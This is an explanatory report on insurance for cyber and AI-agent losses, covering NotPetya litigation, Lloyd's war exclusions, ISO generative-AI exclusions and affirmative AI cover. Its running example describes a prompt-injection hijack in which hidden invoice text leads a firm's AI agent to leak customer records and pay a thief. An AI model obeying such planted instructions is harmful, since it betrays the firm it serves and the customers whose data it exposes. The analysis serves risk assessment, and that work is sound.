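Attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program that firms use to send invoices and tax data to Ukraine's government, and hid malicious code in its updates. On 27 June 2017, that code let the NotPetya malware into the networks of firms that had installed the updates. NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines at the drug maker Merck in 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. It displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their files. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia.

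Merck claimed under 26 "all risks" property policies, which covered any physical loss they did not specifically exclude and counted corrupted data as physical loss. The policies provided a total of $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. The law firm Simmons & Simmons puts the claim at $1.4 billion in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. Many of the insurers settled during the case, but eight were still contesting the claim at the time of the appeal, with $699,475,000 in dispute.

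Merck's insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. Merck disputed this, but the courts never decided the question because they held that the exclusion would not apply even if Russia was responsible.

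The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that both sides knew states sometimes carry out cyberattacks, yet the insurers had left their wording virtually unchanged for years, so Merck could expect it to mean traditional warfare. On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit but argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected that argument, holding that the exclusion required military action and that judges should give the words of an exclusion their narrowest meaning.

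The appeal judges also reviewed a century of war cases. One court had applied a war exclusion when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burnt it down. Another had refused to apply one after two armed men hijacked a Pan Am airliner and an explosion later destroyed it. In a 1922 case, two ships in a wartime convoy collided. They were sailing together only because of the war, but bad navigation caused the collision, so the court did not treat it as a war loss. The appeal judges thought NotPetya's link to any military objective was just as weak.

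*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, an article by Kennedys, a law firm that acts for insurers, calls the trial ruling wrong. It objects that the judge added an undefined idea of "traditional" war to a clause that doesn't mention it, and relied on cases from before the internet. The objection has some force because the clause expressly applied in peacetime. But the insurers could have named cyberattacks in the clause and didn't.

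The food company Mondelez sued Zurich after the insurer cited a similar exclusion in a property policy to refuse a NotPetya claim of more than $100 million. They settled in late 2022 on undisclosed terms. Merck's case reached New Jersey's highest court, where business groups filed the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023). Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, also on undisclosed terms, before the court ruled.

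### Lloyd's and state-backed attacks

Merck's property insurers faced a cyber loss they had probably never priced, a problem the industry calls silent cyber. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates underwrite insurance, began to address this problem before the courts ruled. In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered that every policy either exclude losses from a cyber event or expressly cover them, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The order applied first to policies covering the policyholder's own property, and later to liability and reinsurance.

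That order clarified which policies covered cyberattacks but left open whether cyber policies should cover attacks by states. In August 2022 Lloyd's announced that stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks, or at least those that seriously impair a country. In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Rachel Turk (2024), Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, explained that a state may attack to disrupt another state, and so may design the attack to cause failures across a whole economy. Turk also accepted that many state-backed attacks are not like this, and that other events can cause such failures too.

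The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents underwriting businesses at Lloyd's, published four model clauses in November 2021 and replaced them in January 2023. All four exclude losses from war and from cyberattacks carried out as part of a war, but they differ in how they treat other state-backed attacks.

| Clause | State-backed attacks outside a war |
|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | Excludes all of them |
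| LMA 5565 | Excludes those that do major harm to a state; covers the rest up to a specified limit |
| LMA 5566 | Same exclusion; covers the rest without the special limit |
| LMA 5567 | As 5566, but still covers affected computers outside the harmed state |

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the 2023 version of LMA 5567, sets a high threshold for major harm. A country counts as an "impacted state" only if an attack has a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning through the disruption of an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. If this clause had governed Merck's claim and Ukraine had been the only impacted state, Merck's American computers would have fallen under the exception for computers outside an impacted state. But the exception doesn't apply to attacks carried out as part of a war,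 and insurers could have argued that NotPetya was part of the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2014.

The insurer must also show that a state was behind the attack. Under the 2021 clauses, such as the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, this depended mainly on attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers were located. Until that government named a culprit, the insurer could rely on its own "objectively reasonable" inference, and the clauses provided that "no loss shall be paid" in the meantime. A policyholder could therefore have waited a long time for payment because of a suspicion. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) also pointed out that the government making the attribution might itself be the attacker.

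The 2023 clauses dropped the freeze on payment, and each now has an A and a B version. In the A version, the two sides consider any objectively reasonable evidence available, which may include an official attribution, and the insurer keeps the burden of proof. The B version omits attribution, and the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023) warns that an insurer needs prior agreement from Lloyd's to use that version.

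The LMA also broadened its definition of a cyber operation. The 2021 definition covered disrupting, manipulating or destroying information. In 2023 the LMA added copying and removing information, so the definition also covers data theft, including a leak of 40,000 customer records.

Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) criticised Lloyd's for broadening the traditional war exclusion. A defender of the clauses told Insurance Journal, in *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023), that they were aimed at "catastrophic events that insurance cannot possibly sustainably cover". That fairly describes LMA 5567, but not LMA 5564, which excludes a state-backed theft from a single small firm. The Lloyd's Market Association's web page, *Cyber War Clauses*, gives no advice on whether any of the clauses will be effective.

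### The ransomware cap that failed

Insurers can lose disputes over caps just as they can over exclusions. Insurance Business' *Court blocks HSB's ransomware sub-limit in first-of-its-kind cyber ruling* describes how criminals encrypted the systems of CiCi Enterprises, a restaurant company, in May 2022 and threatened to publish its data. CiCi had a $3 million cyber policy from HSB with a $50,000 retention. Negotiators reduced the ransom from $2 million to $400,000, and CiCi put its total loss at over $1.2 million. HSB accepted that four parts of the policy applied but paid only $250,000, citing an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) that capped ransomware losses.

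In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the endorsement did not cap the policy's cover for extortion. The endorsement limited HSB's liability "solely with respect to the coverage afforded under this endorsement", but did not specify what that coverage was. It also did not name the policy's cyber extortion cover, and its list of cyber events treated a ransomware event as separate from an extortion threat. Two other endorsements in the same policy, on cryptojacking and funds transfer fraud, named the parts of the policy they changed, so HSB evidently knew how to specify which cover an endorsement modified.

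The judge found no earlier ruling on a ransomware sublimit. CiCi's claims for breach of contract and unfair practices were due to go to trial. But the parties settled, and the judge dismissed the suit in late May, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Dismisses $1.2M Cyber Liability Coverage Suit After Parties Settle* (2026). No appeals court reviewed the reasoning, so other judges can disagree with it.

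The same mistake in an AI endorsement would be worth $290,000 to the firm in the invoice example. The firm collects $500,000 if the $500,000 cap on AI losses is valid, and $790,000 if the cap fails and the policy covers both parts of the loss.

### The AI exclusions

Insurers are now repeating with AI what they did with cyber, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, thinks they are doing it faster. In the United States the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of Verisk, writes the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

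- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury;
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form, which covers a firm's products and completed work.

The Insurance Services Office's two exclusions, *Exclusion* (2025) for personal and advertising injury and *Exclusion* (2025) for products and completed work, define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The language model inside an agent clearly fits this definition. A fraud filter that only scores payments is harder to classify, since a score might count as a "response". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* questions whether policyholders, or even insurers,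 can always tell which systems an AI exclusion covers.

The American insurer W. R. Berkley went further with form PC 51380, an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the form excludes claims over the use or development of AI, a company's AI policies and procedures, and even a failure to spot content that someone else made with AI.

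American insurers generally file new forms with state regulators, who have put up little resistance to AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites reporting by The Information that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 a review had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states. The headline goes beyond this evidence, because the review counted records in state filings, and a filing allows an insurer to attach an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies carry it. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

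The ISO forms remove little coverage from the firm in the invoice example, because its general liability policy would not have paid for the stolen $240,000 anyway. They do remove one unlikely basis for covering the records leak, a claim that emailing the files counted as publishing them and invaded customers' privacy. The forms would matter much more if a hijacked agent controlled machinery and someone got hurt.

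Exclusions in crime and cyber policies matter most when a payment is stolen. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, from the Big I, the trade association for independent insurance agents, reports sweeping exclusions in crime policies but not yet in cyber policies. Fenwick similarly calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But Regulation Tomorrow says insurers have recently begun adding AI exclusions and sublimits to cyber policies too.

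### When the agent was only the route

Suppose a crime or cyber policy used the ISO wording to exclude any loss "arising out of" generative AI. The firm could argue that the loss arose out of theft and that the agent was only the means. It could cite the rule in *Merck* that courts read exclusions narrowly, and the convoy collision case, where a background condition did not count as the cause.

Those authorities may not be enough. The policy in the convoy case required that warlike operations be the proximate cause of the loss, but courts commonly read "arising out of" as requiring only a looser connection. The *Merck* judges themselves listed cases in which New Jersey's highest court had enforced broad exclusions because the words were clear. That court applied an exclusion for claims arising out of employment to a wrongful dismissal. It also applied an exclusion for claims "in any way connected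 with" a company's operations in certain New York counties when a shop worker was hurt using a machine that the company supplied and maintained.

The facts are also against the firm. The thief's text had no effect until the model read it and treated it as an instruction. The agent then searched for the records and made the payment. Because the thief deceived the AI itself, a judge would find it hard to call the AI mere background to the loss.

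The argument is stronger when the model contributes less to the loss. If a thief steals an employee's password and uses the agent only to search the files faster, the theft would probably have happened anyway. If the thief exploits an ordinary bug in the software that connects the agent to the bank, and the model never reads the thief's text, the loss has hardly anything to do with generative AI.

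The ISO wording is also broad because it doesn't specify whose AI must be involved. A criminal might use a chatbot to write an email that fools an employee. If a crime policy had the same wording, the insurer could try to exclude the resulting loss even if the firm had never used AI.

No leading case has settled how courts will interpret the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that there was still no bellwether ruling, and Lyons's December article describes the disputes as still to come.

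### Proving that a state was behind the hijack

Under LMA 5564A, the insurer in the invoice example would have to show that a state carried out, directed or controlled the attack. State involvement is plausible, since North Korea's hackers steal money for their government. Investigators could trace the $240,000, examine the servers that sent the invoice and compare both with earlier campaigns. The hidden text would be less useful. Malware often contains reused code that helps analysts link it to a particular group, but anyone can easily copy a few sentences of ordinary English.

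No intelligence agency is likely to investigate one firm's $840,000 loss. Even after NotPetya hit companies all over the world, the US and UK governments took months to publicly blame Russia, in 2018. Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported concern that the Lloyd's requirement would cause more disputes because state backing is so hard to establish.

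Under LMA 5567A, the insurer would also have to prove major harm to a country, and one firm's loss falls far short of that. If the same text had hijacked payment agents at hundreds of banks, the firm could lose its cover because of the harm to others, even though its own loss was the same. To prove that harm, the insurer would need evidence about losses at companies it had never insured.

So the insurer will rarely be able to prove that this exclusion applies to a single hijack, but the exclusion can still delay the claim. Simmons & Simmons describe insurers advancing the cost of responding to a breach while reserving the right to refuse the claim later. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. Most of the insurers still contesting the claim on appeal had refused it in August 2018, and the last of the litigation ended more than five years later.

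### Proving that an upstream model failed

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers, because one failure could strike many customers at once. An outage would be simple to prove, since the provider's service notices and the firm's error logs would show when the model stopped responding. But in a hijack the model keeps working, so the insurer has to show that following a thief's instructions counts as a failure.

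If David C is right that developers may never completely remove this weakness, in one sense the model did nothing unusual. Treating every successful injection as a model failure would remove almost all cover for hijacked agents, since most agents run on another company's model. A narrower reading would require a specific failure at the provider, such as a faulty update, a broken filter or tampering with the model.

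Investigators could test for a faulty update by running the hidden text through the model many times. They would need the exact version the firm used, the full text the model received and the firm's own settings. If the model followed the hidden text in 60 runs out of 100 and the previous version did so in only 5, that would be good evidence that the update made the model easier to hijack. But if the previous version followed it in 57 runs and a rival's model in 62, there would be no sign of a failure particular to this provider, because with 100 runs and a true rate of 60 per cent, chance alone typically moves the result by about five runs either way.

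The result might also show that the failure was in the firm's own software rather than upstream, if the model obeys only when that software fails to mark the invoice as untrusted.

Much of this evidence belongs to the provider, which has no contract with the insurer. The provider may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone investigates, and only its staff may know which filters were running that day. A court could order it to hand over records, but that would be expensive for an $840,000 claim. The insurer has the burden of proof, so missing evidence helps the firm.

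EchoLeak would be an easier case, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and a public database records it. But an exclusion limited to "model providers" still might not apply, because the flaw was in how Copilot as a whole handled email and files.

Cyber insurers already have a rough template for such a clause in their exclusions for infrastructure failures. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a set of notes on individual wordings, explains that the wording from the broker Marsh does not apply to infrastructure under the policyholder's control. If insurers used the same test for AI models, a firm running a freely available model on its own servers would keep its cover, while one renting the identical model from a provider might lose it. The test makes sense for outages but much less for prompt injection, because the same hidden text could hijack the model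 in either case.

An insurer worried about many simultaneous losses could avoid most of these problems by tying the exclusion to a public event. For example, it could exclude losses from a flaw that the provider has confirmed in writing and that affected more than a stated number of customers. An isolated hijack would then stay covered, and neither side would have to argue about what counts as a failure.

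### Proving any use of AI

An exclusion for any use of AI is much easier for the insurer to prove. The insurer has to show only that the firm used AI and that the loss was connected to it. The firm will usually have supplied that proof itself, because to satisfy the policy's trigger it must produce logs showing that the model read the hidden text and then made the payment. In the invoice example, the firm would lose its whole claim.

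It is harder to prove that AI contributed to a loss when the AI belongs to the attacker. No test can reliably show whether a machine wrote a short fraudulent email, so an insurer would struggle to prove it did without the criminal's own records. AI's role can also be hard to isolate when it is part of ordinary office software. Nick Studer, who runs the risk business at Marsh, said that when AI merely extends a risk, it would be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes its money arranging insurance for businesses, so it has reason to oppose exclusions that make policies less useful.

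### Correcting the price or postponing the dispute

Insurers have a good case for some kind of exclusion. Merck's property insurers faced a $1.4 billion claim for a type of loss that few people had in mind when the war exclusion took shape. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, so that one error leads to thousands of claims. Lam argues that underwriters who can't exclude an exposure they haven't charged for may refuse the customer altogether. The history of cyber insurance partly supports him, since exclusions from ordinary policies helped create a market for dedicated cyber cover.

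Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) that restored the cover removed by generative AI exclusions. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary but warn that they widen the gap in cover. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date", so insurers seem to be reacting mainly to losses they fear.

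Vague exclusions can also leave insurers covering losses they did not charge for. In the earlier pooling example, one firm in a hundred suffers the $840,000 loss each year, so the expected loss is $8,400 per firm. An insurer that covers this loss without charging for it underprices each policy by $8,400. A clear exclusion leaves the expected loss with the firm, which can then look for other cover or put tighter limits on its agent.

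Now suppose the exclusion is so vague that courts uphold it half the time, and that each side spends $150,000 on lawyers per claim. The insurer's expected annual cost is $4,200 in claims plus $1,500 in legal fees. This total of $5,700 is $2,700 less than under silent cover. The firm's expected cost is also $5,700, so the two sides together bear $11,400 a year for an $8,400 risk, with the extra $3,000 going to lawyers. Because the insurer still saves money, it may accept vague wording even though the two sides are worse off overall. Silent cover can also lead to wasteful legal fees when its trigger is unclear.

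By this measure, the ISO wording would work fairly well for a hijack like the one in the example, where the AI's role is obvious, and badly for frauds in which AI played a minor part. Competition may restrain insurers more than regulators have. McMullin expects some insurers to hold back from sweeping exclusions because they make a policy less attractive, and others to cover AI risks for an extra premium.

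## What explicit cover insurers sell

Some insurers instead explicitly cover AI risks in their policies, which the trade calls affirmative cover. Such cover is still the exception. Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of the risk from agents remains in silent cover.

A buyer in late 2026 can get affirmative cover either through wording in a cyber policy, often an endorsement, or through a separate AI policy. For the firm in the invoice example, the choice matters most for the stolen $240,000, because cyber insurers have been more willing to explicitly cover stolen data than a payment made by a deceived agent.

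### AI wording in cyber policies

In 2024 Coalition introduced an endorsement that widened its definition of a security failure or data breach to include an "AI security event", in which AI technology causes a computer system's security to fail. Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) says the company has since added AI wording to its standard cyber policy, partly because of persistent worries about prompt injection.

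Coalition's *AI Coverage*, a chart of sample claims, includes one very like the records leak: an attacker uses prompt injection against an AI tool to steal customer data, and the policy's breach response cover applies. The chart gives much less guidance on the invoice payment, because in all its examples of payment fraud the criminal fools an employee, for instance with a cloned voice or a deepfake of the finance chief. The 2024 endorsement extended payment-fraud cover to instructions that criminals send using AI, but the invoice thief sent ordinary text to an AI. Coalition also warns that the chart is not a contract or a guarantee of cover.

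Insurance Journal's new-products column, *Markets/Coverages* (2026), describes more endorsements that Coalition announced in December. They deal with faulty AI output, AI-generated media content, breaches of AI regulations, and LLMjacking, in which attackers take over a company's AI accounts and run up usage charges. The LLMjacking cover pays those charges but doesn't pay for harm caused by a hijacked agent.

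Cowbell (2026), another American cyber insurer, launched Prime One in April for firms with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Cowbell describes its AI cover as including "manipulation leading to data exposure or system compromise", which fits the records leak well. Stolen money comes under a separate cyber crime clause for social engineering and fraudulent fund transfers, so the firm would still have to show that a transfer by its own agent qualifies. Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage*, a blog post promoting the policy, mentions prompt injection as a threat but doesn't quote any policy wording that names it.

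AXA XL has sold a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy since October 2024. According to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, the endorsement is for businesses that develop their own generative models, and it covers data poisoning, failure to get permission to use copyrighted and other material, and liability under the European Union's AI Act. A firm that only rents a model would get little from it. Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a model, whereas the invoice thief attacked a model already in use.

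Two British insurers, Beazley and CFC, have also added AI wording. On 17 September Beazley confirmed affirmative AI cover in its cyber and technology E&O policies. Alessandro Lezzi, its head of cyber risks, told clients they were protected in a cyber attack, "AI-driven or otherwise", Insurance Journal reported. Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, points out that the endorsement addresses attackers' AI but leaves questions open about the client's own. A week later Beazley added cover for firms that suspend a malfunctioning AI system before it does serious harm, according to Insurance Journal. A firm that noticed strange payments and switched off its agent might try to claim under this cover, but it would have to argue that an agent following a thief's instructions is malfunctioning.

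CFC (2026) announced in June that it was adding AI wording to seven policies. It named hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact), AI-generated content and model drift (loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data). Its media policy also applies cyber cover when "AI hallucinations or LLM prompts" cause unexpected downtime. A malicious prompt could trigger this cover, but the invoice hijack caused no downtime.

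### Stand-alone AI policies

The best-known sellers of separate AI policies are small specialists, including AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer), Armilla and Testudo. These three are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while insurers, many of them at Lloyd's, carry the losses.

Leung and colleagues describe AIUC's and Armilla's products as liability policies with AI triggers. AIUC's public materials list hallucination, intellectual property infringement and data leakage by agents. Armilla's materials list "AI Model Error Liability" and "AI Agent Failures". Testudo began underwriting in January 2026 and sells AI liability cover to mid-sized firms.

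With a trigger such as "agent failure", the firm might not have to argue about whether access was unauthorised. It might not even have to prove that the hidden text existed, since a misread account number could also count as an agent failure. But these are liability policies, so they could cover claims from the 40,000 customers and still pay nothing towards the stolen $240,000, unless the insurer has added cover for the firm's own losses.

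Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, backs the performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. The premium rises with the volume of use, and each guarantee has its own limit. Such guarantees suit gradual problems such as drift much better than a hijack. For example, if a vendor guarantees that its agent will handle 98 per cent of invoices correctly, and the agent's only error in 100,000 invoices is one payment to a thief, it still easily meets the guarantee.

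Cowbell's new stand-alone policy, which goes on sale on 1 January 2027, comes closest to covering the whole invoice hijack. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy is triggered by an "AI Incident", which can involve "adversarial manipulation". One example is an agent manipulated into issuing fraudulent payments. The "Direct Transaction Loss" cover pays for money the firm cannot recover, and the policy also covers the cost of preserving evidence. The listed benefits don't clearly include notifying 40,000 customers, so the firm would still want a cyber policy for much of the $600,000.

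| Product | Causes that its public description names | Records leak | $240,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, cyber | Prompt injection, for data theft | Good prospects | Doubtful |
| Cowbell Prime One, cyber | Manipulation of AI systems | Good prospects | Depends on the fraud clause |
| AXA XL, cyber endorsement | Data poisoning, usage rights, EU AI Act | Depends on the main policy | Depends on the main policy |
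| Beazley, cyber endorsement | Attacks that use AI | Depends on the main policy | Depends on the main policy |
| CFC, seven policies | Hallucination, AI content, drift | Depends on the main policy | Depends on the main policy |
| AIUC, stand-alone | Hallucination, infringement, data leakage | Customers' claims | Unlikely |
| Armilla, stand-alone | Model errors, agent failures | Customers' claims | Unlikely |
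| Munich Re aiSure | Underperformance | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Cowbell AI Liability, from January 2027 | Manipulation, including fraudulent payments | Partly | Good prospects |

The last two columns are estimates from public descriptions, and the signed policy would decide a real claim.

### How much of the market is affirmative

Leung and colleagues tried to measure the whole market in May 2026. They listed 55 threats, from prompt injection to model drift, and 26 products, including affirmative AI policies, ordinary lines such as cyber and crime, and exclusion forms. Using public materials, three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and product as affirmative, silent, excluded or no public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency but made the final decisions themselves and settled disagreements by discussion.

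No position was found in 969 cells. Of the other 461, 52.7 per cent were coded as affirmative, 27.5 per cent as silent and 19.7 per cent as excluded. In the full grid, five products are coded as affirmative for indirect prompt injection, compared with eight for hallucination and nine for intellectual property infringement.

The researchers call the affirmative share an upper bound because they coded advertised cover as affirmative without seeing the policy. A product page that named hallucination, for example, counted as affirmative for hallucination, and a broad phrase such as "AI Agent Failure" could count for any threat it plausibly covered. A signed policy may contain conditions or exclusions that the product page leaves out, so coding the actual wording would produce fewer affirmative cells.

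Even a perfect count would not measure how likely a claim is to succeed. Each cell has the same weight, however many customers the product has. AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo together account for 137 of the 243 affirmative codes, or 56 per cent, largely because they describe their cover broadly. The count also came before Beazley's and CFC's announcements.

The coders marked no product as explicitly covering or excluding the lethal trifecta. They marked the main affirmative products and ordinary cyber cover as silent on it. The trifecta is a way of setting up an agent, and insurers usually name events that follow from a bad setup, such as a data leak, just as a fire policy names fire and not faulty wiring. A policy coded as silent could therefore still pay for a leak from an agent with all three powers. Leung and colleagues complain that public products don't appear to price this setup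 directly, so a firm with a dangerous agent may pay about as much as one with a safer design.

Insurers also don't seem to have chosen threats by how often they occur. A companion study that Leung and colleagues cite matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven affirmative codes and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three codes. Drift certainly happens, but it is rarely reported in the news. Insurers probably cover it more because it is easy to measure against a guarantee than because of how often it occurs.

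### Limits and premiums

AIUC has the highest published limit, at $50 million. Armilla is next at $25 million, which it reached in January 2026, and Prime One offers up to $10 million. Any of these limits would easily cover the $840,000 invoice loss, so for a firm of that size, the trigger and sublimits matter more than the overall limit. For the largest companies, the available limits are still small. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. That would be at least 20 times AIUC's current maximum, probably in layers from several insurers.

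Sublimits are harder to find. In April the broker Assured (2026) discussed a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley were introducing them for LLMjacking and for regulatory fines linked to AI misuse. A sublimit caps the payout, but it can still improve a policy that didn't clearly cover the loss before.

Published premiums are even harder to find. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, estimates that a $5 million limit costs $15,000 to $45,000 a year, or 0.3 to 0.9 per cent of the limit, depending on the agent's autonomy, the sector and how well the firm manages its AI. This is weak evidence because the source is anonymous, and even a confirmed premium would show only that an insurer is willing to sell at that price.

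At the 70 per cent loss ratio from the pooling example, a $15,000 premium leaves $10,500 for claims, enough to pay one $840,000 loss a year for every 80 policies. A $45,000 premium would pay for one such loss for every 27 policies. Nobody outside the insurers can check which is closer to the actual loss rate. Leung and colleagues found no affirmative AI product with a published record of how its claims had developed, and Armilla and AIUC had each been selling this cover for less than two years. A new seller may also accept a low price to win customers and learn from their claims.

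### Britain and the United States

British insurers appear to be adding explicit cover for AI while American insurers exclude it. Fenwick finds that insurers that address AI explicitly more often exclude it than affirmatively cover it, and its main example is the American ISO form. S&P Global cites a report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. In *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, McGee (2026) reports that the British insurers Beazley and CFC added affirmative AI wording over the summer and autumn, most recently to CFC's intellectual property policy.

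American and British insurers do differ, but less than it appears, because much of the contrast comes from comparing different kinds of policy. The American exclusions are mainly in general liability and directors' and officers' policies, while Beazley's additions are in cyber and technology cover. American cyber specialists such as Coalition and Cowbell have also added affirmative wording. *Mayflower and Hadron launch US dedicated affirmative AI liability program* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) describes an American programme in the lines where exclusions are spreading, with explicit AI cover for errors and omissions, employment practices, and directors and officers. CFC is the best evidence for a British difference, since its seven policies include management and professional liability.

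Individual companies don't divide neatly by country either. Chaucer, which has syndicates at Lloyd's, carries the risk for Prime One and some of Armilla's policies. Chubb, which has sought AI exclusions in the United States, gives British brokers a list of questions to raise with clients, including whether the client's cyber policy covers prompt injection.

The British wording may also add less cover than the announcements suggest. Beazley's endorsement addresses AI risks "already covered" in its cyber policies, so its main benefit is certainty. An American exclusion, by contrast, can remove cover a firm had. Trout and colleagues want Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority or the Council of Lloyd's to press insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date, much as Lloyd's did with cyber in 2019. But such an order wouldn't guarantee more cover, because insurers could comply by excluding AI.

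London insurers are considering exclusions. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a law firm's presentation for the Lloyd's Market Association, lists them alongside endorsements and stand-alone policies. Its specimen definition of AI includes systems that infer from their input how to make "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". The invoice agent fits this definition. Another definition it quotes covers systems that create content "in response to user prompts", which might miss an agent that starts work whenever an email arrives. The broader definition would help the firm using the agent if it appeared in a clause granting cover, but would hurt the firm if it appeared in an exclusion.

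### Choosing between an endorsement and a separate policy

Michael Phillips, who oversees cyber underwriting at Coalition, argues that insurers should cover AI explicitly in cyber and technology E&O policies rather than in a separate policy. Coalition sells cyber policies, so he has an interest in this view, but the invoice example partly supports him. A hijack that causes both a leak and a theft is simpler to claim under one policy, with one retention and one insurer. With two policies, the insurers may dispute which pays first. Leung and colleagues also think prompt injection will most likely remain a cyber claim in the near term, with AI policies covering what cyber policies don't.

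Suppose this firm's cyber policy covers the records leak but not the payment, and so pays $550,000. A separate policy covering the payment, with its own $50,000 retention, would pay another $190,000. If one firm in a hundred suffers this hijack each year, the separate policy would pay out an average of $1,900 a year per firm. The lowest premium in AgentInsured's range is nearly eight times that amount.

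The firm might do better to ask its cyber insurer to change the payment-fraud clause so that it treats an instruction the firm's software acts on the same way as one that deceives an employee. The firm could also ask for a higher payment sublimit, in case its agent makes several transfers.

A separate policy makes more sense for a firm whose worst losses don't involve a criminal. If an agent deletes a database or gives a client bad advice, a cyber policy may not pay, and the firm's other policies may now exclude AI. A company that runs agents for hundreds of clients may also need a larger liability limit than its existing insurer will offer. The buyer should check whether the policy covers its own losses or only claims by others, and whether it explicitly covers manipulation. If it doesn't, the buyer would have to argue that a hijack is an agent failure. The buyer may also have to pass an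 audit first, since AIUC ties its cover to its own standard, AIUC-1.

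## How an applicant's agents are assessed

Before selling any of these policies, an insurer has to work out how risky the applicant is. Cyber insurers have mostly used questionnaires for this, and their track record suggests how well it would work to simply add a page about AI agents.

### The security questionnaire

A firm applying for cyber insurance fills in an application form, also called a proposal form, which asks about its revenue, its line of business, the personal data it holds and its security. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 forms from Britain, the United States and Australia, dated 2016 to 2023. The forms asked an average of 26 security questions, though some had fewer than five and one had 168. Insurers can follow up with interviews, site visits, audits or automated tools, but Adriko and Nurse think many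 rely mainly on the form, especially for small firms, whose premiums don't pay for much investigation.

Early forms left large gaps. Researchers examined 24 British and American forms from 2008 to 2016 and found that 23 asked about malware protection and 19 about backups. Only one asked whether the firm set up its computers to a standard configuration, and none asked for an inventory of hardware and software. One form mentioned administrative privileges, the power to change a system's settings, but only for social media accounts.

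Later forms cover more subjects. Adriko and Nurse compared the forms they studied with Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme backed by the British government. Of these forms, 84 per cent asked about firewalls, 69 per cent about secure configuration and 60 per cent about user access control. These figures are generous, because a single question on a subject counted as covering it.

### Which answers predict claims

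Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, tested such questions against real claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). It matched organisations' answers to a long self-assessment with its American claims records from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the share of firms answering "no" that reported an incident by the share of firms answering "yes" that did. A ratio of 2 means that firms that answered "no" were twice as likely to report one. Some of these incidents never led to an insured loss.

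| What the firm said it did | Ratio | Firms answering yes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enforced secure settings automatically (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on its computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Aimed to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sent staff test phishing emails at least yearly | 1.76 | 89% |

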